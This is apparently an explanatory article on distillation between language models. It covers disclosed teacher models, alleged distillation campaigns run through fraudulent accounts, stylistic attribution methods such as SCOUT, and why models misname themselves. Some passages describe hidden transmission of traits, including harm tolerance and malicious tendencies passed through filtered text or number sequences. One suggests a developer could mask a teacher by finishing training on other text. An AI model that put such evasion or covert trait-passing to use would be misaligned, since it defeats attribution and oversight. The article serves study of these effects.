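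To find which tokens were responsible for the effect, Tang and Yen looked for positions where the two teachers would have chosen different next tokens. These made up about 2% of the text and often fell on ordinary words such as "how", "rather" and "hold". Leaving them out of the loss shrank the difference between the two Granite students by 59% and between the two Qwen students by 29%. Leaving out the same number of other tokens did not have this effect. No reader would notice this pattern, and a developer could not filter it out with a list of forbidden words, as FastChat's cleaning script did with "openai" and "chatgpt". The difference between the students remained when Tang and Yen had another model rewrite the answers before training. Preference training afterwards made the students more cautious overall, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students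 of the original Qwen3-32B.

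## Released models: disclosed sources, accusations and traces in the text

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researchers choose the teacher model, so they know which model produced the training text. For a released model, outsiders have to rely on what its developer has published, what the teacher's owner alleges, or traces in the model's answers.

### Teachers that developers have named

A developer's own account is the strongest evidence, especially if the training data is public. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) used models with documented teachers to test a method for tracing a model's teacher. These models show how varied the teachers have become since 2023.

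| Student models | Teacher | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (7B, 13B and 32B) and OLMoE | GPT-4o | preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 (7B and 32B) | DeepSeek-R1 | preference training, then reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, built on Qwen and Llama models | DeepSeek-R1 | none |
| Skywork-OR1 32B and AceReason 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | reinforcement learning |
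| Sky-T1 (7B and 32B) | QwQ-32B-Preview | reinforcement learning and more QwQ text (7B), preference training (32B) |
| DeepDive (4B and 30B) | GLM-4.6 | reinforcement learning |
| Merlinite 7B | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | reinforcement learning from a model's feedback |
| Dream-7B | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | further fine-tuning in four later versions |

The OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data. For OLMo 2 it used the fine-tuning data from its earlier Tülu 3 project, which includes answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For OLMo 3 it switched to reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. For every model except Dream-7B, the table lists only the teacher model that Jang and colleagues tested for, and the training data may also include text from other models.

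In early 2023, developers who wanted to imitate the best available assistant had little choice but ChatGPT. Most of the teachers in the table have no connection with OpenAI, and several are open models that developers can run on their own machines. American companies use Chinese teachers too. Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines generated early post-training data for its Inkling model with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. A student trained on Kimi or R1 will pick up its teacher's habits, and these will include ChatGPT's only as far as the teacher shares them.

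A disclosure shows that a model was trained on a teacher's text, but a report that names no teacher is weak evidence that there was none. Anthropic, like OpenAI, bans training competing models on its outputs, as Jang and colleagues note, so a company that did this has a reason not to disclose it.

### What the accusations rest on

In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed public accusation, alleging that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

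In a letter to two US senators on 10 June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the developer of Qwen, of illicitly extracting capabilities from Claude. Reuters saw the letter and reported on it in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters's request for comment. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports which abilities the alleged campaign targeted.

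| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | software engineering, reasoning in agents |

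In the three February cases, Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. The metadata in one case matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

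Logs like these can show that a company collected Claude's answers, but not what it did with them. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic is an interested party. The MiniMax case is the closest to complete, because Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much of Claude's text a student model learned from. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are about twice the number of conversations used to train Vicuna, and MiniMax's 13 million are nearly 190 times as many as Vicuna's. But an agent working on a single programming task can send a model dozens of requests. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used some requests to have Claude grade answers against a rubric, which provided rewards for reinforcement learning. A student model trained this way learns to write answers that Claude scores highly,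 without having to reproduce Claude's sentences. Interconnects, a newsletter on language models, says more generally that most distillation consists of using a model to process and refine existing data.

Other requests would have produced text for a model to imitate directly. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and Anthropic says that Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Since most of the effort went into coding and tool use, the models trained on Claude's outputs may have learned more about how Claude works through a task than about how it talks to people.

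The dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how little outsiders can establish about whether a model was trained on another's outputs. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a week Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at that point that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

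China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation about K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the statement. In September the ministry called further US allegations groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times. The ministry is right that distillation is common, as the disclosed teacher models show, but this has no bearing on whether Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers.

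A company can also obtain a teacher's text without contacting the teacher's servers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying third-party conversations as much harder to block than direct collection. ShareGPT offered such conversations for free in 2023. A model can also pick up Claude's habits indirectly. Inkling may have inherited some of them through Kimi K2.5 if Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, though Anthropic's account does not settle whether it did.

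### A company that reportedly refused

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly bans its researchers from training on rivals' outputs. Semafor's *ByteDance forbids distillation of rival AI models* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation. The fullest account in English is Pekingnology's *ByteDance's Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*, which summarises a report by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous sources.

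In 2023, according to this account, some ByteDance engineers used text from OpenAI's API in research on a small model. The company introduced checks on such use that April and then banned GPT's text from its training data. It later sampled its own models' answers and measured how closely they resembled GPT's, partly to find out whether the people it paid to write or label training data had secretly used GPT. Such secret use can put another model's text into a company's training data without the company having decided to use it.

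ByteDance's researchers reportedly asked for an exception at least three times, first after the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and most recently after Kimi K3. The last time, they suggested using only open models, which they could run on ByteDance's own servers. The founder, Zhang Yiming, refused that too. The researchers are still allowed to distill ByteDance's own models.

If the ban held, ByteDance's models would make a useful comparison. If they still wrote like other companies' models, direct copying could not fully explain the similarity. But the evidence for the ban is second-hand, and the company's continued checks suggest that it did not assume compliance. Even with perfect compliance, the web pages that base models train on would still contain ChatGPT's answers.

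### Identifying a teacher by its grammar

ByteDance looked for distillation by comparing finished text with a suspected teacher's, but companies and governments rely largely on patterns of use rather than on anything visible in the finished model, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*. Two groups of researchers have tried to identify a teacher from its student's answers alone.

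Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the answers of five open models (two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B). They first tried the two most obvious ways to identify a student model's teacher, and both failed. One was to measure which teacher's answers were most similar to the student's in wording or meaning. A classifier using only this similarity did barely better than chance. For example, when the teacher was the smaller Llama 3, the student's answers to one set of science questions were slightly closer to those of the larger Llama 3 and of Mixtral than to its teacher's. Answers to the same question share much of their vocabulary whoever writes them, which can hide the teacher's influence.

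The other test checked which teacher assigned the highest probability to the student's text. Gemma assigned a much lower probability than expected to its own student's film-review summaries. Language models usually assign higher probabilities to text they have written themselves, so a teacher would be expected to do the same for its student's text.

The method that worked better uses parts of speech rather than the words themselves. A program labels every word with its part of speech, so "let me try" and "help him start" both become verb, pronoun, verb. Wadhwa and colleagues took the 50 most common sequences of four labels in the teachers' answers and recorded which ones occurred in each text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise the five teachers from these records, then tested whether it could name the right teacher from the students' texts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

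| Dataset | Task | Parts of speech | Sequences of one to four words | BERT, a neural text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | summarising medical papers | 71% | 68% | 55% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 69% | 56% | 44% |
| CNN-DailyMail | summarising news | 60% | 58% | 46% |
| QuaRel | comparing quantities | 59% | 50% | 35% |
| Alpaca | following instructions | 55% | 56% | 51% |
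| Rotten Tomatoes | summarising film reviews | 54% | 44% | 40% |
| OpenbookQA | elementary science | 51% | 48% | 38% |

These are the figures in the paper's results table. Its prose gives somewhat different ones, such as 68% instead of 71% for PubMed.

Sun and colleagues reported a higher accuracy, 98.9%, for telling apart two students of different teachers, but their classifier was trained on the students' own answers and had only two sources to choose from. Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier was trained only on the teachers' outputs, so it could succeed only where the students had kept their teachers' writing patterns. Its advantage over a classifier based on word sequences was smallest on Alpaca, the dataset most like ordinary use of an assistant.

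### SCOUT

Jang and colleagues also work with parts of speech, but they compare the model under test with a profile of each possible teacher instead of classifying its answers one by one. Their method, SCOUT, has six steps:

1. Give the same prompts, usually 200, to the model under test and to every candidate teacher, and keep the first 2,000 characters of each answer.
2. Replace the words with parts of speech and count all sequences of three, four or five.
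3. Average each candidate's counts over all its answers to obtain its profile.
4. Drop the 15% of sequences whose frequency varies least among the candidates, relative to its average, because habits common to all of them cannot identify anyone.
5. Measure the distance between each answer of the tested model and each profile. This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts, so it depends on their proportions and not on the length of the answer.
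6. Adjust each distance for how close the other candidates come to the same profile.

The last step produces the score

Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σ [δᵢ(S, T) − μᵢ(T)] / σ(T),

where S is the model under test, T a candidate and N the number of prompts. For prompt i, δᵢ(S, T) is the distance between S's answer and T's profile, and μᵢ(T) is the average distance of the other candidates' answers from that profile. The spread of those other distances over all prompts, measured by their standard deviation, is σ(T). The candidate with the lowest score is the best match, and SCOUT can abstain if the runner-up is too close.

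An invented example shows why the adjustment matters. Suppose a model's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.25 from candidate B, so B seems the likelier teacher. The other candidates are on average 0.40 from A and 0.24 from B, with a spread of 0.05 in both cases. The model's score is then (0.30 − 0.40) / 0.05 = −2 for A and (0.25 − 0.24) / 0.05 = +0.2 for B. A now seems the likelier teacher, because the model is unusually close to A but only about as close to B as the other candidates are.

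Many of the sequences reflect habits a reader could notice. On mathematics problems, Llama 3.3 put its steps under numbered headings, Qwen3-8B repeatedly wrote "let me", and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS dropped subjects and articles, as in "Need third". An older Llama model wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 answers.

Jang and colleagues tested SCOUT on two released models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's text, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and on twelve models that other groups had made from them by further training. For ten of the twelve, that training used reinforcement learning or similar methods and no more of R1's text, while the other two were trained on more of it. SCOUT had to choose each model's teacher from ten candidates, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of everyday prompts. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1.

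| Method | Mathematics, two prompt sets | Conversation, two prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Wadhwa and colleagues' classifier | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12 and 12 | 1 and 1 |
| DistillDetect, using the model from before distillation | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| DistillDetect, using the model from after distillation | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

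DistillDetect, an earlier method, compares the probabilities the tested model assigns to text with those assigned by the same model before distillation. Outsiders often do not have that earlier version, whereas SCOUT needs only text. SCOUT traced both of DeepSeek's student models to R1 and correctly did not link either of the underlying Qwen models to R1.

Most of the methods did well on mathematics, where R1's long deliberations are easy to recognise. Only SCOUT succeeded on the conversation prompts, which were harder. The twelve models derive from two parent models and one teacher, so they count as far fewer than twelve independent successes.

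In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the teacher. They trained small models on about 1,000 answers each from GPT-OSS, Llama 3.3 or Qwen3-8B, and kept 19 mathematics students and 19 conversation students that had improved through the training. SCOUT identified the right teacher on two separate prompt sets for 18 of the mathematics students and 15 of the conversation students. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, SCOUT abstained every time. About a thousand answers, a tiny fraction of the exchanges that Anthropic alleges, can therefore leave a recognisable signature.

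### How long the signature lasts

Developers of open models sometimes publish a version from each stage of training, so researchers can follow the teacher signature over time. Jang and colleagues did this for thirteen models, including the OLMo, Sky-T1 and DeepDive models in the first table. They measured how much closer each version was to its teacher than to the other candidates. In all 68 measurements, this difference was larger than for the base model. Of these measurements, 26 were taken directly after training on the teacher's text and 42 after later preference training, reinforcement learning or both.

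The strength of the signature sometimes changed. Of the twelve descendants of R1's students, seven had a stronger signature than their parent model on one set of mathematics problems, but only three did on the other. The signature probably survives because a model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers. If the reward depends only on whether the result is correct, the training does not favour a different sentence structure.

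A student model can also pick up signatures from two teachers. Dream-7B, which had learned from both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved towards the signatures of both, and so did all four of its later versions. Dream-7B is a diffusion language model, which repeatedly revises a whole passage instead of writing from left to right, so a model can inherit signatures even if it doesn't generate text in the usual way.

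The signature is much less durable when a student is then trained on a different teacher's answers. Jang and colleagues trained each of 18 students on 800 answers from a second teacher, testing both alternative teachers separately, which gave 36 cases. SCOUT identified the new teacher in 16 cases after only 40 answers, in 33 after 120, and in all 36 from 200 onwards. SCOUT's attribution did not change for any student trained on 800 more answers from its original teacher.

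In a separate run with 1,000 new answers, the researchers removed the second teacher from the list of candidates to test whether SCOUT could still identify the first. It did so in all 18 cases after 20 new answers, in 15 after 50, and in only 6 after all 1,000, which is the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates.

A teacher's style can thus survive preference training and reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning on answers from another source can quickly mask it. However, the students in this experiment had trained on only about 1,000 answers from their first teacher, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands might change more slowly. If a developer switched from ChatGPT's outputs to those of R1 or Claude, the most recent teacher is probably the easiest to detect. A company that wanted to hide a teacher could therefore finish training on text from another source.

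### What a match or an abstention can prove

SCOUT can only choose from the list it is given, so it should abstain if the real teacher is missing. The threshold for abstaining has to come from cases with known answers. When Jang and colleagues set it using students of other teachers, the number of correct decisions to accept or abstain in the mathematics experiment fell from 74 of 76 to 58. SCOUT still abstained for every student whose teacher was missing, so all the errors were abstentions for students whose teacher was on the list.

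The teacher is harder to identify when the candidates are related. Jang and colleagues tested seven models that had learned from R1. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT traced all seven to R1. When they added the other six models in the group as possible teachers, SCOUT traced only one correctly. The classifier and both judging models also got only one right, while DistillDetect, which had access to the model from before distillation, still got six. In a real dispute, the candidates might include several generations of Claude and other companies' models that had themselves learned from Claude. Text alone might then be enough to identify the family but not the specific teacher.

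An abstention does not clear a model either, as the experiments with a second teacher show. The link between accuracy and total variation distance that applied to Sun and colleagues' classifier also limits any test of this kind. If two equally likely training histories would produce text distributions separated by a total variation distance TV, no test based only on the text can identify the right history with an accuracy above (1 + TV) / 2. Once later training has made the distributions identical, no such test can exceed 50% accuracy, though the company's records may still show which history is correct.

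## Why models say they are ChatGPT or Claude

Asking a model who made it is the quickest way to check whether it was trained on another model's answers, but its reply can be misleading. If a model from another company answers "OpenAI", many people conclude that the company trained it on ChatGPT's answers. They are sometimes right, but a model can also pick up a name from web pages, and a developer can change what a model calls itself with a few hundred examples or a line in the system prompt.

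### Models that gave another model's name

In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT. When the AI researcher Lucas Beyer tried to reproduce this on 27 December, the model called itself ChatGPT in five of eight answers and DeepSeek-V3 in the other three, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*.

Moonshot's models have claimed to be Claude. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey from early 2026, found that Kimi K2.5 introduced itself as Claude in reply to "hi". *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that Kimi K3 did so in four of ten runs on 17 July 2026, the day after its release. By 20 July it called itself Kimi in all ten runs, which suggests that Moonshot had fixed the problem on its servers. The same post summarises tests in which Ryan Greenblatt asked K3 and other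 models about their identity. The Qwen and GPT models gave 48 answers each and never claimed to be Claude. Most of K3's claims came in response to one wording of the question.

Claude has made the same mistake. When asked its name in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT. When asked in Chinese which company had developed it, it named DeepSeek. These answers suggest that a wrong name doesn't always mean a model was trained on another model's answers. Otherwise, Anthropic would have had to train Claude on the answers of two competitors, with the effect showing only in Chinese. Google's Bard also once said, in Chinese, that Baidu had developed it.

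A reader commenting on the early-2026 survey gave a simpler explanation. Some models whose training text dates from before 2022 say they are Siri or Alexa if post-training has not given them a name. They presumably learned those names from text about the two voice assistants, since neither was a source of training answers.

### How common wrong names are

Three surveys have counted models that misstate who they are or who made them.

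| Survey | Models tested | Models with a wrong identity | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I'm Spartacus*, 2024 | 27 | 7 | 26% |
| *Just Ask*, January 2026 | 41 | 11 | 27% |
| *Some models don't identify with their official name*, early 2026 | 102 | 38 | 37% |

The 2024 survey, *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues), asked each model up to 77 questions and stopped at the first wrong answer. The largest survey sent 56 queries to each model and also counted any model that gave at least one wrong answer. Under this rule, the share of models counted depends heavily on how many questions a survey asks. A model that errs independently on 1% of questions has a 1 − 0.99⁷⁷ = 54% chance of at least one error in 77 questions, but only a 10% chance in ten. The higher share in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the problem has grown.

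In the largest survey of how often models misidentify themselves, DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave another model's name in 77% of its responses, Kimi K2.5 in 39% and the older DeepSeek V3 in 16%. Ordinary users would probably see lower rates, because the survey used no system prompt and excluded 25 models whose providers insert a hidden system prompt.

Models that misidentify their developer mostly name one of the best-known ones. In *Just Ask* (2026), five models named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one. Baidu's ERNIE was an exception, naming an "OpenCore AI". *STEMMA* (2026) also found that models that were wrong about their developer mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

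How often models identify themselves correctly also varies widely by language. The *Data Explorer* from ZenMux, a company that sells access to AI models, reports each model's rate in ten languages. The rate for hy3-preview ranges from 0.9% in French to 98.2% in simplified Chinese, and the rate for Claude Opus 4.8 ranges from 67% in Chinese to 100% in German. A model can fail this test without naming a competitor, but the pattern fits Sonnet 4.6's mistakes. It also suggests that developers teach a model its name mainly in a few languages, and that this training only partly carries over to others. Li and colleagues took advantage of this by testing models from English-speaking countries in Chinese and Chinese models in English.

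Reasoning before answering helps some models identify themselves correctly. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tried to persuade four reasoning models, two from OpenAI and one each from Google and Anthropic, that they were something else. The models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason first, were easier to confuse. But reasoning cannot supply a name that training left uncertain. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale's reasoning contained the words "As ChatGPT, I should respond", and its answer followed from that.

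### Hallucination as an explanation

Li and colleagues asked whether the confused models were copies of the models they claimed to be. They gave the models questions from HC3, the corpus of human and ChatGPT answers, and counted how often each part of speech occurred in their replies. If pᵢ and qᵢ are the counts for part of speech i in two models' output, the distance between the models is

d(p, q) = √Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)².

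Versions of the same model were generally close. Two sizes of GPT-2, for example, were only 0.9 apart. But the confused models differed markedly from the models they had claimed to be. Li and colleagues concluded that the confused models were separate models and that their wrong names were hallucinations.

The comparison is good evidence against repackaging, where a company puts its own name on someone else's model. Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek, was suspected of this in 2023 after it appeared to acknowledge OpenAI as its developer and directed a user to an OpenAI page. iFlytek denied repackaging a model and blamed training data that many developers share. By the time of the survey, Spark answered every identity question correctly.

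But the comparison cannot rule out distillation. A student trained partly on ChatGPT's answers has a different base model and a lot of other training text, so its word counts can differ greatly from ChatGPT's. Wadhwa and colleagues found that overall similarity often failed to identify the teacher even when they had trained the student themselves. Calling the error a hallucination also doesn't explain why models so often hallucinate the same few names. Li and colleagues give a better explanation, which is that a model without specific training on its identity falls back on its pretraining text, which mentions other models.

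### An attempt to measure distillation

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used two measures and treated models giving the wrong name for themselves as a sign of distillation.

- Identity consistency is about what a model says of itself under questioning designed to bring out contradictions. A strict score gives the share of attempts in which it claims to be another known model.
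- Response similarity is about how closely a model's answers resemble those of GPT-4o. A judging model compares style, logical structure and content and gives a score from 1 to 5.

When asked about their identity, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost none.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o of August 2024 |
|---|---|
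| GPT-4o of May 2024 | 4.240 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.174 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.141 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.102 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 4.045 |
| Phi-4 | 4.045 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.898 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.880 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.740 |
| Doubao-Pro | 3.720 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.628 |

Lee and colleagues concluded that most well-known models were highly distilled, with Claude, Gemini and Doubao as exceptions. To check the similarity score, they fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its score on one set of prompts rose from 3.554 after one pass to 4.222 after three. This shows that copying raises the score, but it doesn't rule out other causes of a high score. Because GPT-4o was the reference, the score could also miss copying from other models. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet when asked about its identity, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT.

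The most revealing result comes from comparing base models with the assistants made from them.

| Model | Claims to be another model, base | Claims to be another model, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

The base models probably gave wrong names more often because they had learned from web text that an AI assistant is usually called ChatGPT. Post-training then gave them a name of their own. Lee and colleagues instead attribute the difference to a higher degree of distillation in base models. That is hard to accept, because developers normally train on a teacher's answers during post-training, and the wrong names became rarer at that stage.

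A model can learn to claim an identity from very little training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's assistant. Only 220 of the 940,000 examples in its training set concern its identity, yet Tülu 3 learned from them to credit itself to the Allen Institute, and sometimes credited other companies' models to the institute too.

### Passing on a name without mentioning it

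In July 2026, Ziqian Zhong tested whether a teacher's answers can pass on its name even if they never contain it. Zhong described the experiment on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of AI and rationality, and a follow-up there, *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, repeated part of it. Zhong's procedure was as follows:

1. Take everyday prompts from No Robots, a dataset with answers written by people, and leave out its category of chatbot role-play.
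2. Have six teachers answer the same prompts: GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Keep the human answers as a control.
3. Remove every example that mentions a model, a developer or AI in general, about 1.2% of the total, and keep 1,000 examples from each source.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the student on each set with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. At 64 examples per step, one pass takes 16 steps.
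5. Ask each copy 22 identity questions, eight times each and without a system prompt, and have GPT-4.1-mini classify the 176 answers.

The table shows the main results for OLMo-3-32B, one of nine base models in the experiment.

| Teacher | Claim counted | Before fine-tuning | After human answers | After the teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | to be GPT | 25.6% | 45.5% | 70.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | to be Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 52.8% |
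| Claude Sonnet 5 | to be Claude | 4.0% | 2.8% | 54.0% |

When asked casually who it worked for, the model named OpenAI in seven of eight answers after training on GPT-4o's text, and Anthropic in seven of eight after training on Sonnet 4's. None of the 1,000 training examples mentioned either company.

Even training on human answers raised the share of GPT claims by 20 points. This was partly because the model named an AI model in 62.5% of its answers, up from 50.0%, but GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51.1% to 72.7%. Learning to answer questions helpfully was apparently enough to make the model more likely to call itself ChatGPT. The GPT-4o result should therefore be compared with the human control, which leaves an effect of 25 points.

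Zhong trained each student with only one random seed, so we don't know how much the figures would change in another run. Small differences, such as the 1.2 points (two answers) between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, are not meaningful. The increase in claims to be Claude, from 5 to 93, is far too large to come from chance in sampling the answers.

### How a base model links a style to a name

According to Zhong, the base model has already learned what text by ChatGPT or Claude looks like and what its writer calls itself. Fine-tuning on Claude's answers makes the model write like Claude, so it also calls itself Claude. This fits Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, which holds that a model learns in pretraining to simulate the many characters in its training text, because it could not otherwise predict their words.

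Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of how this would work:

P(name | style) ∝ P(style | name) × P(name).

The last factor is how common a name is among AI assistants in the pretraining text. After fine-tuning on human answers, OLMo-3-32B claimed to be GPT 80 times and Claude 5 times, a ratio of 16 to 1. For Claude to become the likelier name, the fine-tuning answers would have to be more than 16 times as probable coming from Claude as from ChatGPT. If each of 1,000 answers were only 1% more probable coming from Claude, and each counted as independent evidence, together they would be 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as probable. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, but it shows how many faint stylistic cues could together outweigh a strong default.

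Zhong found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT in OLMo-3's pretraining corpus and 65,831 of DeepSeek, a ratio of more than 950 to 1. This could explain why training on DeepSeek-V3's answers hardly changed what OLMo-3-32B called itself. Some corpora also contain whole conversations with a model. In one example from Dolma, an earlier Allen Institute corpus, a user asks why anyone should take an interest in Claude, and Claude describes itself and Anthropic in its usual style, which links the name directly to the style.

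Older corpora contain almost no such text. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) searched the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a corpus from 2020, and found no instance of "as an AI language model". The phrase is rare in Dolma and roughly 10,000 times as frequent in the post-training datasets the paper examined. Pythia, a family of base models trained on the Pile, was the only one of Zhong's nine families that did not claim to be GPT significantly more often after learning from GPT-4o. Claims to be Claude rose significantly only in more recent models, and claims to be Gemini only in Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Size also seemed to matter, since the larger OLMo-3 and Qwen3.5 models responded more strongly than smaller ones.

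The explanation also accounts for the weak effect of GPT-5.5. Its style has moved away from that of the earlier ChatGPT versions that are most common in the pretraining text, so a base model is less likely to connect it with the name ChatGPT. Sonnet 5 generally had a weaker effect than Sonnet 4, although not in OLMo-3-32B. When students gave a version, they mostly named an older and more famous model from the teacher's family. For example, a Qwen3.5 model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version number must have come from outside the 1,000 answers, most likely from the pretraining text.

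Models that had already gone through post-training gave much less consistent results. Of ten such models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B changed the most. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, GPT-OSS only became more likely to say it was GPT, and Inkling responded only to Gemini's answers. Zhong could compare the base and assistant versions of two models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B, and in both cases the base version changed much more. Developers can apparently protect a model from picking up another name by training it thoroughly on its own.

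### Style, or something else in the text

To test whether style was responsible, Zhong had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in caveman speech without Markdown. A list of territories under bold headings became sentences like "Brazil have many cities." Zhong then trained the three assistants that Sonnet 4's answers had affected most on the rewritten versions. The effect nearly disappeared in two of them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, claims to be Claude were still 28 points above the control, compared with 66 points after training on the original answers. So something in the content also affected this model, perhaps which points Claude chose to make.

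In the caveman test, however, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote every sentence, which changed the style but also meant that Claude was no longer the writer. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of Claude's recognisable style from the effect of subtler traces that any text by Claude might contain.

To separate the two, the follow-up experiment had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answer prompts like Zhong's while imitating one another, either by name or from three anonymous examples. It then trained three student models on the answers, for 36 combinations in all. An earlier repeat of Zhong's original test with the same students gave broadly similar results. The one clear exception was that training on GPT-4o's answers made a Qwen3.5 base model less likely to call itself GPT, by 25 points.

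Some students were trained on text that one model wrote while imitating another, such as Gemini imitating Claude. On average, their claims to be the imitated model changed by only 0.3 points, while their claims to be the model that wrote the text stayed 17.7 points above the human control. If style alone determined the name, claims to be the imitated model should have increased. The students still picked up some of the imitated style. A classifier trained to tell the three teachers apart gave the imitated model 10.6 points more in the students' writing.

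The imitations were far from perfect, which limits what this proves. In 35 of the 36 combinations, the classifier still attributed the students' writing mainly to the real writer, so a base model that recognised the real writer's style could have picked the same name. This is a weaker explanation for the students trained on Gemini's imitation of GPT. Over three training runs per student, their writing moved about 30 points towards GPT's, but they did not claim to be GPT more often. At least some of the features that a classifier uses to recognise a model therefore differ from those that lead a student to call itself by that model's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 was again the exception, since it shifted towards calling itself Claude when Gemini had imitated Claude.

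### Subliminal learning

When a model picks up a name from text that never mentions it, the effect resembles one called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a teacher model that preferred owls and wrote sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. A tendency to give malicious answers also passed through numbers, even though the researchers had filtered out those with bad associations, such as 666 (Scientific American).

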